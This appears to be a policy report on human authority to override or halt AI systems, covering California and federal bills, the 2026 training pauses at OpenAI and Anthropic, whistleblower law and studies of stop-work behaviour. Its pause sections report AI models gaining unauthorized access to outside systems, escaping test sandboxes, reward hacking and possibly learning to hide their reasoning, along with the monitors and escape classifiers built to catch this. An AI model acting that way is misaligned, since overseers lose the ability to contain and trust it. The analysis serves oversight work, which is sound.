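| | Right to Override Act | AB 2575 | AB 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In a Senate committee | Vetoed September 30, 2026 | Law from January 1, 2027 |
| Freedom to depart from an AI output | Employer's policy must allow timely overrides | State policy favors professional judgment | Employer must take reasonable steps to preserve independent judgment |
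| Punishment for an override | Banned if the override contributed to it | Banned if the override was the only reason | No specific ban |
| Punishment for following the output | No specific ban | Banned if that was the only reason | No specific ban |
| Worker's route to a remedy | Labor Department or federal court | State labor commissioner | None of its own |

### Protecting people who follow the AI system

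Legislators expanded AB 2575's protections for workers as it went through the Assembly. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 2575* (2026) describes a March version that banned retaliation for overriding an output or asking to override one. The April 9 version also protected workers who complied with a system, and declared that employers should not penalize workers for relying in good faith on technology the employer had chosen.

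The argument for protecting workers whether they reject or follow an AI recommendation is that they could otherwise be blamed for either decision. A nurse who rejects a recommendation may be accused of ignoring the protocol. If she follows it and the patient is harmed, the hospital can ask why she didn't notice the error. Blaming her for missing the error seems unfair in many cases, because plausible but wrong advice also misled people with special training in the trials.

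The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers, reported the opposite worry from a committee discussion of the bill on April 17. Members noted that the protection might shield employees from any professional accountability. A therapist who accepts an AI system's finding that a patient is not suicidal, without speaking to the patient, shouldn't escape discipline just because the clinic bought the software.

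The final text kept a narrower protection for workers who complied with an AI output. The employer could not retaliate "based solely on" a worker's override of an output or reliance on it. Workers still had to meet the standard of care, use independent judgment and follow their employer's written procedures. These duties did not include following a procedure that required staff to accept the AI output, so a hospital could not use such a procedure to get around the bill.

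The final version dropped the declaration about good-faith reliance and the explicit protection for asking to override. Losing that protection could have mattered to nurses like Beebe, who need a doctor's permission before they override. The final version also lacked a duty to notify staff that they could override an output, which appears in the California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026).

The word "solely" in AB 2575 would have left a large gap in its protection. A nurse fired partly for overriding a sepsis alert and partly for late notes would probably have lost under that bill, but she could win under the federal bill by showing that the override contributed to her firing.

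Newsom also objected to the "solely based on" standard, but for a different reason. According to Holland & Knight, he considered it impractical and noted that the labor commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. The final text had tried to avoid the expertise problem by not requiring the commissioner to decide whether a worker had met those standards. But a hospital's claim that it fired a nurse for poor care is hard to test without judging the care.

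A future bill could adopt the federal bill's test, which is easier for the worker to meet, and let the commissioner get an opinion from an independent clinician in the same profession. Hospitals can do much the same now. Before disciplining anyone over an override, a hospital could have a nurse or doctor from another department review the decision using only the information available when it was made.

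### Liability for failing to override

The second disputed proposal concerned lawsuits by injured patients. Suppose an AI system recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug and a nurse gives that dose. The patient sues the developer, whose lawyers argue that the nurse should have caught such an obvious error. They call the nurse's failure a "superseding cause", an intervening act that relieves the developer of liability.

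AB 2575 would have barred that defense, and the provision was still in the text Newsom vetoed. The April version covered defendants who had "developed, modified, or used" an AI system. The final version covered those who had "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" one, so it applied more clearly to companies and hospitals than to the staff using the system.

The bar would not have made the developer pay for everything, because companies could still present evidence of other people's fault and of their own precautions, such as clear warnings of the system's limits. If a jury put 30% of the fault on the nurse, the developer could argue that it owed less. The bar also did not apply to malpractice suits against licensed people providing direct care, so the nurse could still have been sued.

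Another California law, still in force after the veto, prevents defendants from escaping liability by claiming that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains. A company can still try to blame the nurse.

A court might well reject that argument, because a failure that the company could easily foresee usually doesn't break the chain of causation. Evidence of automation bias would help the patient. If researchers have repeatedly shown that plausible errors mislead trained clinicians, a developer can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee one misleading a busy nurse. The company's argument would be stronger if the nurse had ignored a large warning or a dose that any nurse would recognize as lethal.

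A hospital buying an AI system can deal with some of this in the contract. It should refuse terms that make its clinicians responsible for every error they fail to catch, and ask the developer to state which errors it expects a clinician to be able to detect. If the developer can't say how a nurse would spot a particular kind of error, her review is a poor safeguard against it.

### What override records can reveal

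Hospital software often records whether a clinician accepted or rejected a recommendation, and when. Hospitals need these records to find faulty tools. If nurses on one ward reject 80% of sepsis alerts for dialysis patients, someone should review the alert. But hospitals could use the same records to rank the nurses.

The federal bill would prohibit employers from sharing override data about a specific professional, or about a group small enough to identify its members. Its definition of that data covers adherence as well as deviation, so it would include a record that a doctor always agrees with the system. The bill doesn't define "sharing", so a hospital might claim that a manager may still see the figures for her own staff, which would defeat much of the bill's purpose.

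According to Holland & Knight, California's SB 947, which takes effect on July 1, 2027, bars employers from disciplining or firing anyone on the basis of software output alone. A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence. A hospital couldn't fire a nurse just because a program rated her overrides excessive, but it could use that rating together with a supervisor's bad review. The supervisor should therefore write the review before seeing the rating.

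Neither protection keeps the records out of court. The federal bill makes an exception for cases involving malpractice, negligence or a violation of the law. If a patient dies after a nurse overrides an alert, the family's lawyer may be able to show that she overrode nine of the previous ten. Her lawyer would then want to know how many of those alerts were false. Records of accepted recommendations can be just as damaging, for example if they show a doctor approved a dangerous order two seconds after opening it.

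A clinician's best protection is probably a short reason written at the time. "Dialysis patient, large infusion may flood lungs, doctor called at 2:10" would let a reviewer see what the nurse knew and did. A menu option such as "not clinically appropriate" would give the reviewer almost no information. The reason belongs in the patient's chart, where the next nurse will see it, while the team that monitors the AI system can study overrides with names removed.

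### When the override is wrong

The strongest objection to easy overrides is that many of them will be mistaken. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Clinicians reject 30 of the wrong ones and 38 (4%) of the 950 sound ones. More than half of their 68 overrides are mistakes, even though they are 15 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a sound one.

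Whether those overrides help patients on balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If following a wrong recommendation and rejecting a sound one are equally harmful, the overrides cause slightly more harm than they prevent. They become worthwhile once following wrong advice does, on average, at least 1.27 times as much harm as rejecting sound advice (38 divided by 30). That seems likely for a large infusion in a patient with failing kidneys. But when a patient may have sepsis, delaying an antibiotic could easily be worse than giving an unnecessary dose.

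A hospital should set different rules for different recommendations, based on how much harm each kind of mistake would cause. A nurse could hold a suggested infusion on her own judgment until a doctor arrives, while a decision to withhold an urgent antibiotic would need a second clinician within minutes. Both rules can protect her from punishment for an honest mistake.

The hospital also has to check accepted recommendations, which it can do by reviewing a random sample. In the invented example, a review of all 68 overrides would find the 38 sound recommendations that clinicians wrongly rejected but none of the 20 wrong ones they accepted. Managers who saw only that review might conclude that staff override too often and press them to comply, which would probably let more wrong recommendations reach patients.

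## Pausing work inside AI companies

A hospital that distrusts an AI system can wait before acting on its advice, but at the companies that build such systems the danger can come earlier, because a model being trained or tested may already be able to run programs and reach other computers. The engineers working with it are likely to notice a problem first. But when OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, paused some of this work in 2026, they presented the pauses as company decisions. Nothing they published about those pauses gives an individual employee the power to halt a training run, a test or a release. Either company might have such a rule in internal policies that outsiders can't see.

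### A short pause that anyone can start

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), written outside the companies, contains a detailed plan for a power to pause work. It describes a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task.

If a junior engineer on this project sees a model trying to break out of its training environment, the plan lets her order an immediate halt. A designated contact carries out the order without needing approval from a manager or anyone else. Senior staff take turns as the contact, and whoever is serving does not interact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people.

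The engineer then has to justify the pause, for example in a report to the internal compliance and risk monitoring teams within an hour. If the threat seems credible, the project's board and a senior government official hear about it within several more hours. The longer the pause lasts, the more senior the person who must approve it. If no one below the board resolves the concern, the board decides whether training resumes.

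Before restarting work, technical staff would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is tolerable. Read literally, this requirement would apply even to a false alarm resolved in ten minutes. A company adopting the plan should require a safety case only for pauses that reach the board.

The plan also has hold points. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each main stage of a model's development, including its first use inside the project and any access to additional systems.

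A company would find parts of this hard to copy. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board its authority, and a single government project wouldn't risk being overtaken by a less careful American rival. A company's directors may also face investors who want the run finished.

### False alarms, idle chips and frightened staff

In a hypothetical training run on 50,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each, an idle hour costs $150,000. If the feared harm would cost $1 billion and a pause would avert half of it, then by the earlier formula a one-hour pause is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 0.03%, or about one in 3,300. A two-week pause costs about $50 million, so the chance of harm would have to be above 10%. A junior engineer could easily have enough evidence for the short pause but far too little for the long one, which is a good reason to let her start a pause but not extend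 it.

How quickly someone can clear false alarms matters more than how many there are. If 500 engineers each stop the run by mistake once every two years, the run halts 250 times a year. If each alarm takes an hour to clear, the run loses about 3% of its time, which costs $37.5 million. If each takes a day, the run is stopped for more than two-thirds of the year.

The real loss may be smaller, because other work can use idle chips and engineers can restart a run from a saved copy of the model. Anthropic went back to such a copy in February 2026, giving up three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the assigned task. The chip-cost example also leaves out the cost of releasing a product late, which could easily be larger.

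Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that an employee might fake a safety concern to sabotage the project. In one alternative, staff could only request a pause, and the compliance or risk team would have to answer quickly. She considers it more cautious to let staff pause work immediately because nobody can rule out a model becoming uncontrollable within hours or even minutes, though she calls the fastest such scenario speculative. Requiring senior approval to continue a pause beyond an hour would limit what a saboteur could do. As with holds on single outputs, nobody should be able to repeat a pause without new evidence.

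The plan is less helpful to an engineer who fears for her job, because she has to defend herself in writing within an hour, probably to people far senior to her. For slower disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent process modeled on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, hears the case, and a surrogate can speak for an employee who wants to stay anonymous. A company could adapt this for emergencies by having the engineer tell the contact what she saw and having the risk team write the report.

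### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

The 2026 pauses followed a series of incidents in which the two companies' AI models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems or otherwise exceeded their instructions. Much of the work the companies paused was reinforcement learning (RL), training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For OpenAI's September pause, the table relies on press accounts of its statements, chiefly The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

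| | OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, July and August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An intrusion by its agents, then signs that its unreleased Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access | Its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during hacking tests |
| What stopped | RL on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned RL run, for longer; Astra work below a new security standard | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models, for 11 days | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones; higher-risk RL tasks, for several weeks |
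| What continued | Smaller training runs and tests | Security testing with AI agents | Apparently, lower-risk training |
| Condition for restart | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and more evidence that models behave as intended | Confidence in additional safeguards | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, and new practices for outside testers |

In each case the company wrote that "we" had paused the work, without naming who proposed or approved the pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the August decision publicly. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, he wrote that the company had always said it would act if models' capabilities were outpacing safety work. An engineer may have prompted any of these decisions, but the published accounts don't show whether one did.

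### OpenAI's two pauses

Right after the July intrusion, OpenAI halted research work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

The Astra pause followed a test result. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated August 7, 2026, says OpenAI concluded the night before that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal Astra work that did not meet its stricter security controls. It had defined this threshold in 2023, well before any of its models came close to it.

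OpenAI restarted work in stages, first moving safety research to the more secure systems. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large RL run on August 28, once the new requirements were in place, while still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI said the work caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that its new monitoring, which continues after the pause ends, uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

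The September pause is harder to date. The Associated Press reported in Business Day that OpenAI halted training hours after a disclosure about its agents on Friday (September 25). But The Tribune reports that training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, which would put the start of the pause around September 20. Both could be right if OpenAI paused some work first and widened or announced the pause later.

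OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as new problems emerged. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's settings, and used them to break out and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It also barred internet access while training its most advanced models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

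Testing the repair by attacking it is much better than taking an engineer's word that it works. But the condition for restarting was OpenAI's own confidence, which nobody else could check, and the company didn't announce the restart until October 23, about three weeks after it happened. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. It's unclear from the news account whether OpenAI had fixed them before October 1. If it hadn't, an outside review might have delayed the restart.

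### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic set a condition for resuming each kind of work. It resumed its internal hacking tests after building a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape from a test environment. The classifier acts as an automatic trip, blocking the action before it runs, ending the task and alerting a person. Outside testers had to agree to a set of practices before they could resume, such as cutting off internet access by default and having the model try to break out under close supervision before the real tests.

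By August 31, most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning was running again. Some high-risk tasks were still on hold pending human review, and others pending a better classifier. In Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), a company spokesperson said the pauses gave Anthropic time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments.

In mid-August, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause development of its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It was probably already holding back some of those models' training tasks. The two are compatible, since suspending risky tasks is much narrower than stopping a model's development. But an employee who heard only the public argument might have concluded that asking for a pause was pointless.

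Anthropic had also frozen changes to its RL tasks for about a month in April. New tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach it to hide its thinking. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks and reinstated those tasks only once someone had fixed them. The freeze let staff continue repairs while preventing them from adding new faults.

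Anthropic also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed accurate warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Reviewers who dismiss accurate automated warnings may also dismiss a junior engineer's, so a company should require a written reason before anyone releases a hold.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

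OpenAI's monitoring rule is the closest either company came to publishing a requirement that staff pause work. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

The best feature of this rule is that silence or uncertainty leads to a pause. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, an employee's pause would presumably lapse if no senior person approved an extension in time. A company could combine the two by letting any engineer start a pause and keeping the run halted until someone records why it is safe to continue. To limit the delay, the decision could pass to a more senior person every hour.

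The rule is much weaker than stop-work authority in other respects. A software alert triggers it, so it doesn't help an engineer who notices a problem the software missed. It applies to teams, and OpenAI's description doesn't cover what happens if one team wants to pause and another disagrees. It is also slow compared with the agents it is meant to control. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes. An agent could do considerable damage in that hour, which is why both companies also use software that can stop some actions automatically.

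### The government's order to withdraw Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model in June 2026 after a government order. According to Perez, Anthropic released the model to the public on June 9. It was the same model as Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use, but with safeguards that diverted requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

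Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. This made the order's effect much broader than its written terms. A company that wants to be able to stop only part of its work has to build a way to separate that part beforehand. OpenAI could review its research jobs one by one in July because it could control them separately.

The government cited a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

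Access returned in stages, the last of which was Fable 5's worldwide return on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the demonstrated method. The Boeing 737 MAX also returned after a known flaw was corrected. Unlike the companies that paused their own work, Anthropic could not restart until an outside authority relaxed its order. That requirement gives the public more protection when the authority is right but can do more damage when it is wrong. Anthropic's customers lost access for almost three weeks over a finding they couldn't examine.

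Two months later, OpenAI told the government about its plan to delay Astra. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official confirming that the company did so voluntarily.

### Protection for reporting

An engineer who raises the alarm needs protection whether or not she can stop the run. Ordinary whistleblower laws generally protect people who report violations, but much of what worries AI researchers isn't illegal. In a 2024 open letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint and objected to confidentiality agreements that kept them from speaking (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

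California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, partly fills the gap. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But it covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer watching a training run at night may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

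SB 53 protects employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It doesn't list independent evaluators such as METR, although they may understand the evidence better than a prosecutor. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for updates to SB 53 that would require companies to monitor advanced models during training and testing. That could help companies detect danger sooner, but it wouldn't by itself give an employee the power to act on it.

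The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on May 15, 2025, would cover more people. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. They would need only a reasonable belief in what they report. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

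KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. The three allege that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the July intrusion. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

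OpenAI denies this. It says all three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who believe the three may hesitate to speak up. Written reasons and an outside review before the dismissals would have made OpenAI's account easier to trust.

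### Authority to stop

None of these protections gives anyone the power to stop a training run. Suppose an engineer sees at 2 a.m. that a model in training is probing the company's network. She messages her manager, gets no answer and halts the run herself. SB 53 might protect her for sending the message, if it covers her job. The company could still discipline her for halting the run without permission and argue that the message wasn't the reason. Section 11(c)'s refusal rule wouldn't help, because she wasn't in physical danger.

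A company can settle this in its own policy by adapting the earlier model clause:

*Anyone working on a training run, test or release, including contractors, may have the duty controller halt it by describing what they saw. If the controller doesn't answer within five minutes, they may halt it themselves. The work stays halted until someone outside the project records why it is safe to continue, and the decision passes to a more senior person every hour. The risk team writes the report. The company will not penalize an honest halt, or an honest report about it to an evaluator the company has approved.*

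The engineer's account must also have permission to stop a run and any programs the model has left active on other machines. The company can check this by having her stop a small run before she needs to stop a large one.

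## Whether people use the authority, and how to test it

An engineer who has both the permission and the account access to stop a training run may still let it continue. Airline pilots are in a similar position on almost every flight, and researchers have measured what they do.

An approach to a runway counts as unstable if, for example, the plane is too fast or badly lined up below a height set by the airline. Company policy then calls for a go-around, which means the crew abandons the landing, climbs away and tries again. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) found that crews go around after only about 3% of unstable approaches. Roughly 4% of all approaches are unstable, so an airline with 100,000 approaches a year would have about 4,000 unstable ones. Its crews would go around after about 120 of those and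 continue toward the runway in the other 3,880 or so.

Those decisions may determine whether many accidents happen. About 65% of all aviation accidents occur during approach and landing. In a study covering 16 years of planes running off runways, the Foundation judged that a go-around could have prevented 83% of the cases. Blajev and Curtis multiply the two figures to estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents, which is a rough upper figure. They concede that the studies behind it are somewhat subjective. Just over half of the planes that ran off the runway while landing had flown a fully stable approach, so the rule on unstable approaches would not have applied until very late, if at all.

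### Why pilots continue

The researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots about their most recent unstable approach or go-around. They asked pilots who had experienced both to recall one, chosen at random, so that differences in the answers would be less likely to reflect differences between the pilots. Pilots were generally not very aware of the risks of landing accidents, and crews communicated poorly about whether to go around. Pilots also thought the limits that define an unstable approach were unrealistic.

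The pilots may be partly right about the limits. Blajev and Curtis acknowledge that the Foundation's guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches that carry very little risk. Go-arounds also have dangers, and crews reported that about one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. The 3% figure therefore doesn't mean that crews ignore serious danger 97% of the time. But if a rule often applies when pilots see no danger, they probably learn to disregard it, including when it matters.

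Blajev and Curtis also surveyed airline managers and concluded that most were disengaged from the problem, citing as evidence that only 164 of the 880 people who visited the survey page finished it. But managers leave surveys unfinished for many other reasons, and the 128 whose answers the researchers used may not be typical.

The report recommends more realistic limits, better communication in the cockpit and follow-up without punishment whenever a crew lands from an unstable approach. It gives priority to automatic alerts, suggesting they could be the most effective single remedy. Perez writes that the industry later responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. With an alert, the crew no longer has to judge whether the approach is unstable, but they still have to decide to go around. Curtis (2017) also proposed that international standards should require airlines to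 track compliance through flight data and should recommend that they set target rates.

An employer using AI could adopt the alert and the follow-up. When an input falls outside the approved range, the screen should show an alert next to the recommendation. If the output still goes through, someone should later ask why.

Commenters on the offshore rule warned that workers hesitate to use stop-work programs, and pilots' behavior also supports that warning. Even when pilots have both permission and a duty to go around, they usually land.

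### Asking workers and watching them

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry for *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018). They concluded that whether workers stop a job depends on its circumstances as well as on their willingness. Havinga and colleagues, summarizing the study, list fear of other people's reactions, disagreement about the risk and doubts about credibility among the obstacles. Experience and job security also mattered. Workers found it easier to stop if their managers and team supported them, and a written policy gave them a reason to point to.

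Focus groups show what people remember and are willing to say in front of others, which may differ from what they do. David Provan, who worked on the study, acknowledges that the team never observed anyone deciding to stop (*How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work).

Jop Havinga observed decisions about stopping work during three months at a water utility, where he went out with six crews that repaired burst pipes and leaks. He had come to study how the company's safety system affected daily work. When he overheard two fairly new operators discussing which jobs they should hand over to someone else, he realized that the crews stopped work all the time.

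Operators stopped at least one job on more than half of the days Havinga observed. Those who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. An operator who stopped a job told the dispatch office what it needed, and another crew took over later. Operators stopped some jobs because they lacked the right equipment or enough people, and others because the work would have run past the end of the shift or cut off customers' water at dinner time. They didn't have to justify these decisions, and they saw them as part of doing the job well rather than as safety measures.

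Checklists had much less effect. Under company rules, crews were supposed to cancel a job if they couldn't meet every requirement, but all but one crew said that some items were impossible. They carried on because the next crew would have faced the same conditions. Havinga saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement, when an operator found that a leak was inside a rail corridor and asked for a railway observer. The operator knew the requirement from memory and never opened the checklist. Stopping made the job safer here because the company could send an observer with the next crew.

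These findings come from one company, and Havinga and colleagues defined a stop very broadly. They counted any job that a crew did not finish, or considered not finishing, at the assigned time with its usual members. Handing over a long repair at the end of a shift is sensible, but it is weak evidence that an operator would halt a dangerous job while a supervisor argued with him. The crews were also less willing to stop when customers had no water, when they would have to leave an open hole in the street, or when nobody could replace them.

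### Whether to train people or change the work

Havinga and colleagues question the two usual ways of encouraging people to stop work, assertiveness training and written policies. Some aviation courses made trainees more willing to challenge their superiors during exercises, but the researchers report that the broader crew training they belonged to has not been shown to improve safety. They also argue that both methods treat stopping as a difficult, momentous decision, whereas the utility's crews stopped work routinely. They recommend giving workers another way to get the job done, preferably one they can arrange themselves.

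The focus groups, by contrast, found written policies useful. The two studies seem reconcilable, because operators at the utility already had much of what a written policy promises. They knew that people had listened to colleagues who stopped because of fatigue and that nobody had punished them. The utility study therefore can't show that workers elsewhere would manage without a written policy.

In the podcast, Provan gives the example of a pilot who refuses to take off in bad weather with 300 passengers on board. Havinga agrees that such difficult decisions exist but expects employers could avoid many of them by organizing work differently. An employer should probably start by making handovers easy, and keep a written guarantee for cases where no one can take over and stopping will make somebody angry.

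In an accounts department, a clerk who doubts an AI-approved invoice could send it to a colleague whose job includes phoning suppliers. The clerk may find a button labeled "needs a phone check" much easier to press than one labeled "stop". But the colleague must be able to do something the clerk can't. If the invoice goes to another clerk with the same screen and deadline, that clerk has no better reason to hold it than the first.

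### The escalator in Somerville

Some stops depend on people who have had no training and have never read a policy. In February 2026, an escalator trapped Steven McCluskey at Davis station. According to Perez, two of the riders who passed him pulled at him briefly before moving on, and the first call for help came after about 20 minutes. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21 a.m., and McCluskey died ten days later.

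The riders who pulled at him tried to help but didn't use the control that would have removed the danger. Similarly, a nurse who notices a wrong dose in an AI-drafted order may correct it for her own patient without thinking to hold the other orders the system drafted that morning.

The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reports that after McCluskey's death, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, emphasized that anyone can press the red stop button in an emergency. The MBTA also began a campaign to remind riders. The neighboring City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises people to look for the buttons at the top and bottom as they approach. This helps because someone who already knows where the button is has one less thing to work out in an emergency.

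On July 31, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. This time someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes, according to Perez. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person just ahead of the woman pressed it and that the woman injured her hand. The MBTA praised the rider who stopped the escalator, according to Elevator World's *Un incident sur les escaliers mécaniques du MBTA ayant entraîné la mort* (2026).

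The campaign may have helped, but two incidents aren't enough to establish that. In July, somebody was on the escalator directly in front of the woman when she fell, whereas in February, riders were using the staircase alongside, shortly before five in the morning, and some may not have understood what they were seeing. People could also have learned about the button from news of the first accident.

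### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of AI incidents. His study doesn't measure workers' willingness to stop work, so this result isn't directly comparable to the riders' response in February, even though it looks worse.

Perez started with the AI Incident Database as it stood in May 2026 and used 80 incidents to develop his coding rules. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the other 1,400, each without access to the other's answers. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. For the remaining 1,213, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been possible. Perez resolved their disagreements under a fixed procedure and decided the contested cases involving AI agents or physical harm himself.

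In 972 incidents, nothing interrupted the system. The other 241 ended in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a company or other private organization | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

The categories don't include a separate entry for a worker's pause. If a company withdrew a product because an employee objected, the incident would probably appear in the first row, with no record of who had objected.

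Perez's data on whether a stop was possible are more relevant to stop-work authority. Of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had one available but didn't use it in 340. Including the incidents in which people did stop the system, a stop was available in about 580, and people used it roughly 41% of the time. In the other 632 incidents, no stop was available, usually because people lacked legal or institutional authority (506 cases) and less often because they lacked the technology (126). But for systems that acted with little supervision, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases, and giving workers permission to stop such a system achieves little without a working control.

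These figures have serious limits. The 41% figure probably understates how often people use an available stop, because the database misses most stops that quietly prevent an accident. Perez also doesn't count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as a stop. After a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall, for example, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counts the incident as having no stop.

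The coding was uncertain. In about 80% of incidents the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% did they agree on whether a stop had been possible. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.32 for the second question. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five. The finding that authority was missing more often than technology also depends on a coding rule that treated deepfakes and similar content as a gap in the law. A reader who thinks nobody can reliably screen out such content would classify many of those cases as technical.

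### Planting faulty outputs

An employer can't learn from these studies whether its own staff would stop a bad AI output, but it can test this by planting bad outputs. Someone outside the department writes faults that resemble real ones and adds them to the normal flow of work, spread across shifts and employees. A separate block must keep any planted fault that staff miss from taking effect. In a hospital, the planted cases should use invented patients, so that nobody changes a real person's treatment.

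Staff should know that the employer plants faults, but not when, and nobody should face discipline for missing one. The faults need to be rare. If one output in ten contains a planted fault, people will check much more carefully than on an ordinary day, and the test will overstate how well they normally do.

Suppose an employer plants 30 faults over three months and staff stop 24 of them, or 80%. With so few faults, the true rate could be quite different. A standard method for estimating the uncertainty, the Wilson interval, gives the limits

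(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed share (0.8), *n* is the number of faults (30) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The limits are about 63% and 90%. The result is therefore compatible with staff who miss more than a third of such faults and with staff who miss only a tenth. An employer that requires at least 75% can't be confident that its staff have met the standard.

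Planting more faults narrows the interval. If staff stopped 120 of 150, the interval would be about 73% to 86%. The employer could reach 150 in a year by planting about three a week. However, the formula assumes that each fault is a separate test of the same group. If one clerk received 20 of the original 30, the 80% would mostly measure how often she stops faults, not how often the group does.

The employer should also find out why staff failed to stop the other six. In this invented case, the breakdown might look like this:

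| Stage | Faults that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The employer planted a fault | 30 | |
| Someone noticed it | 27 | 90% |
| Someone called a stop | 25 | 93% |
| The stop took effect in time | 24 | 96% |

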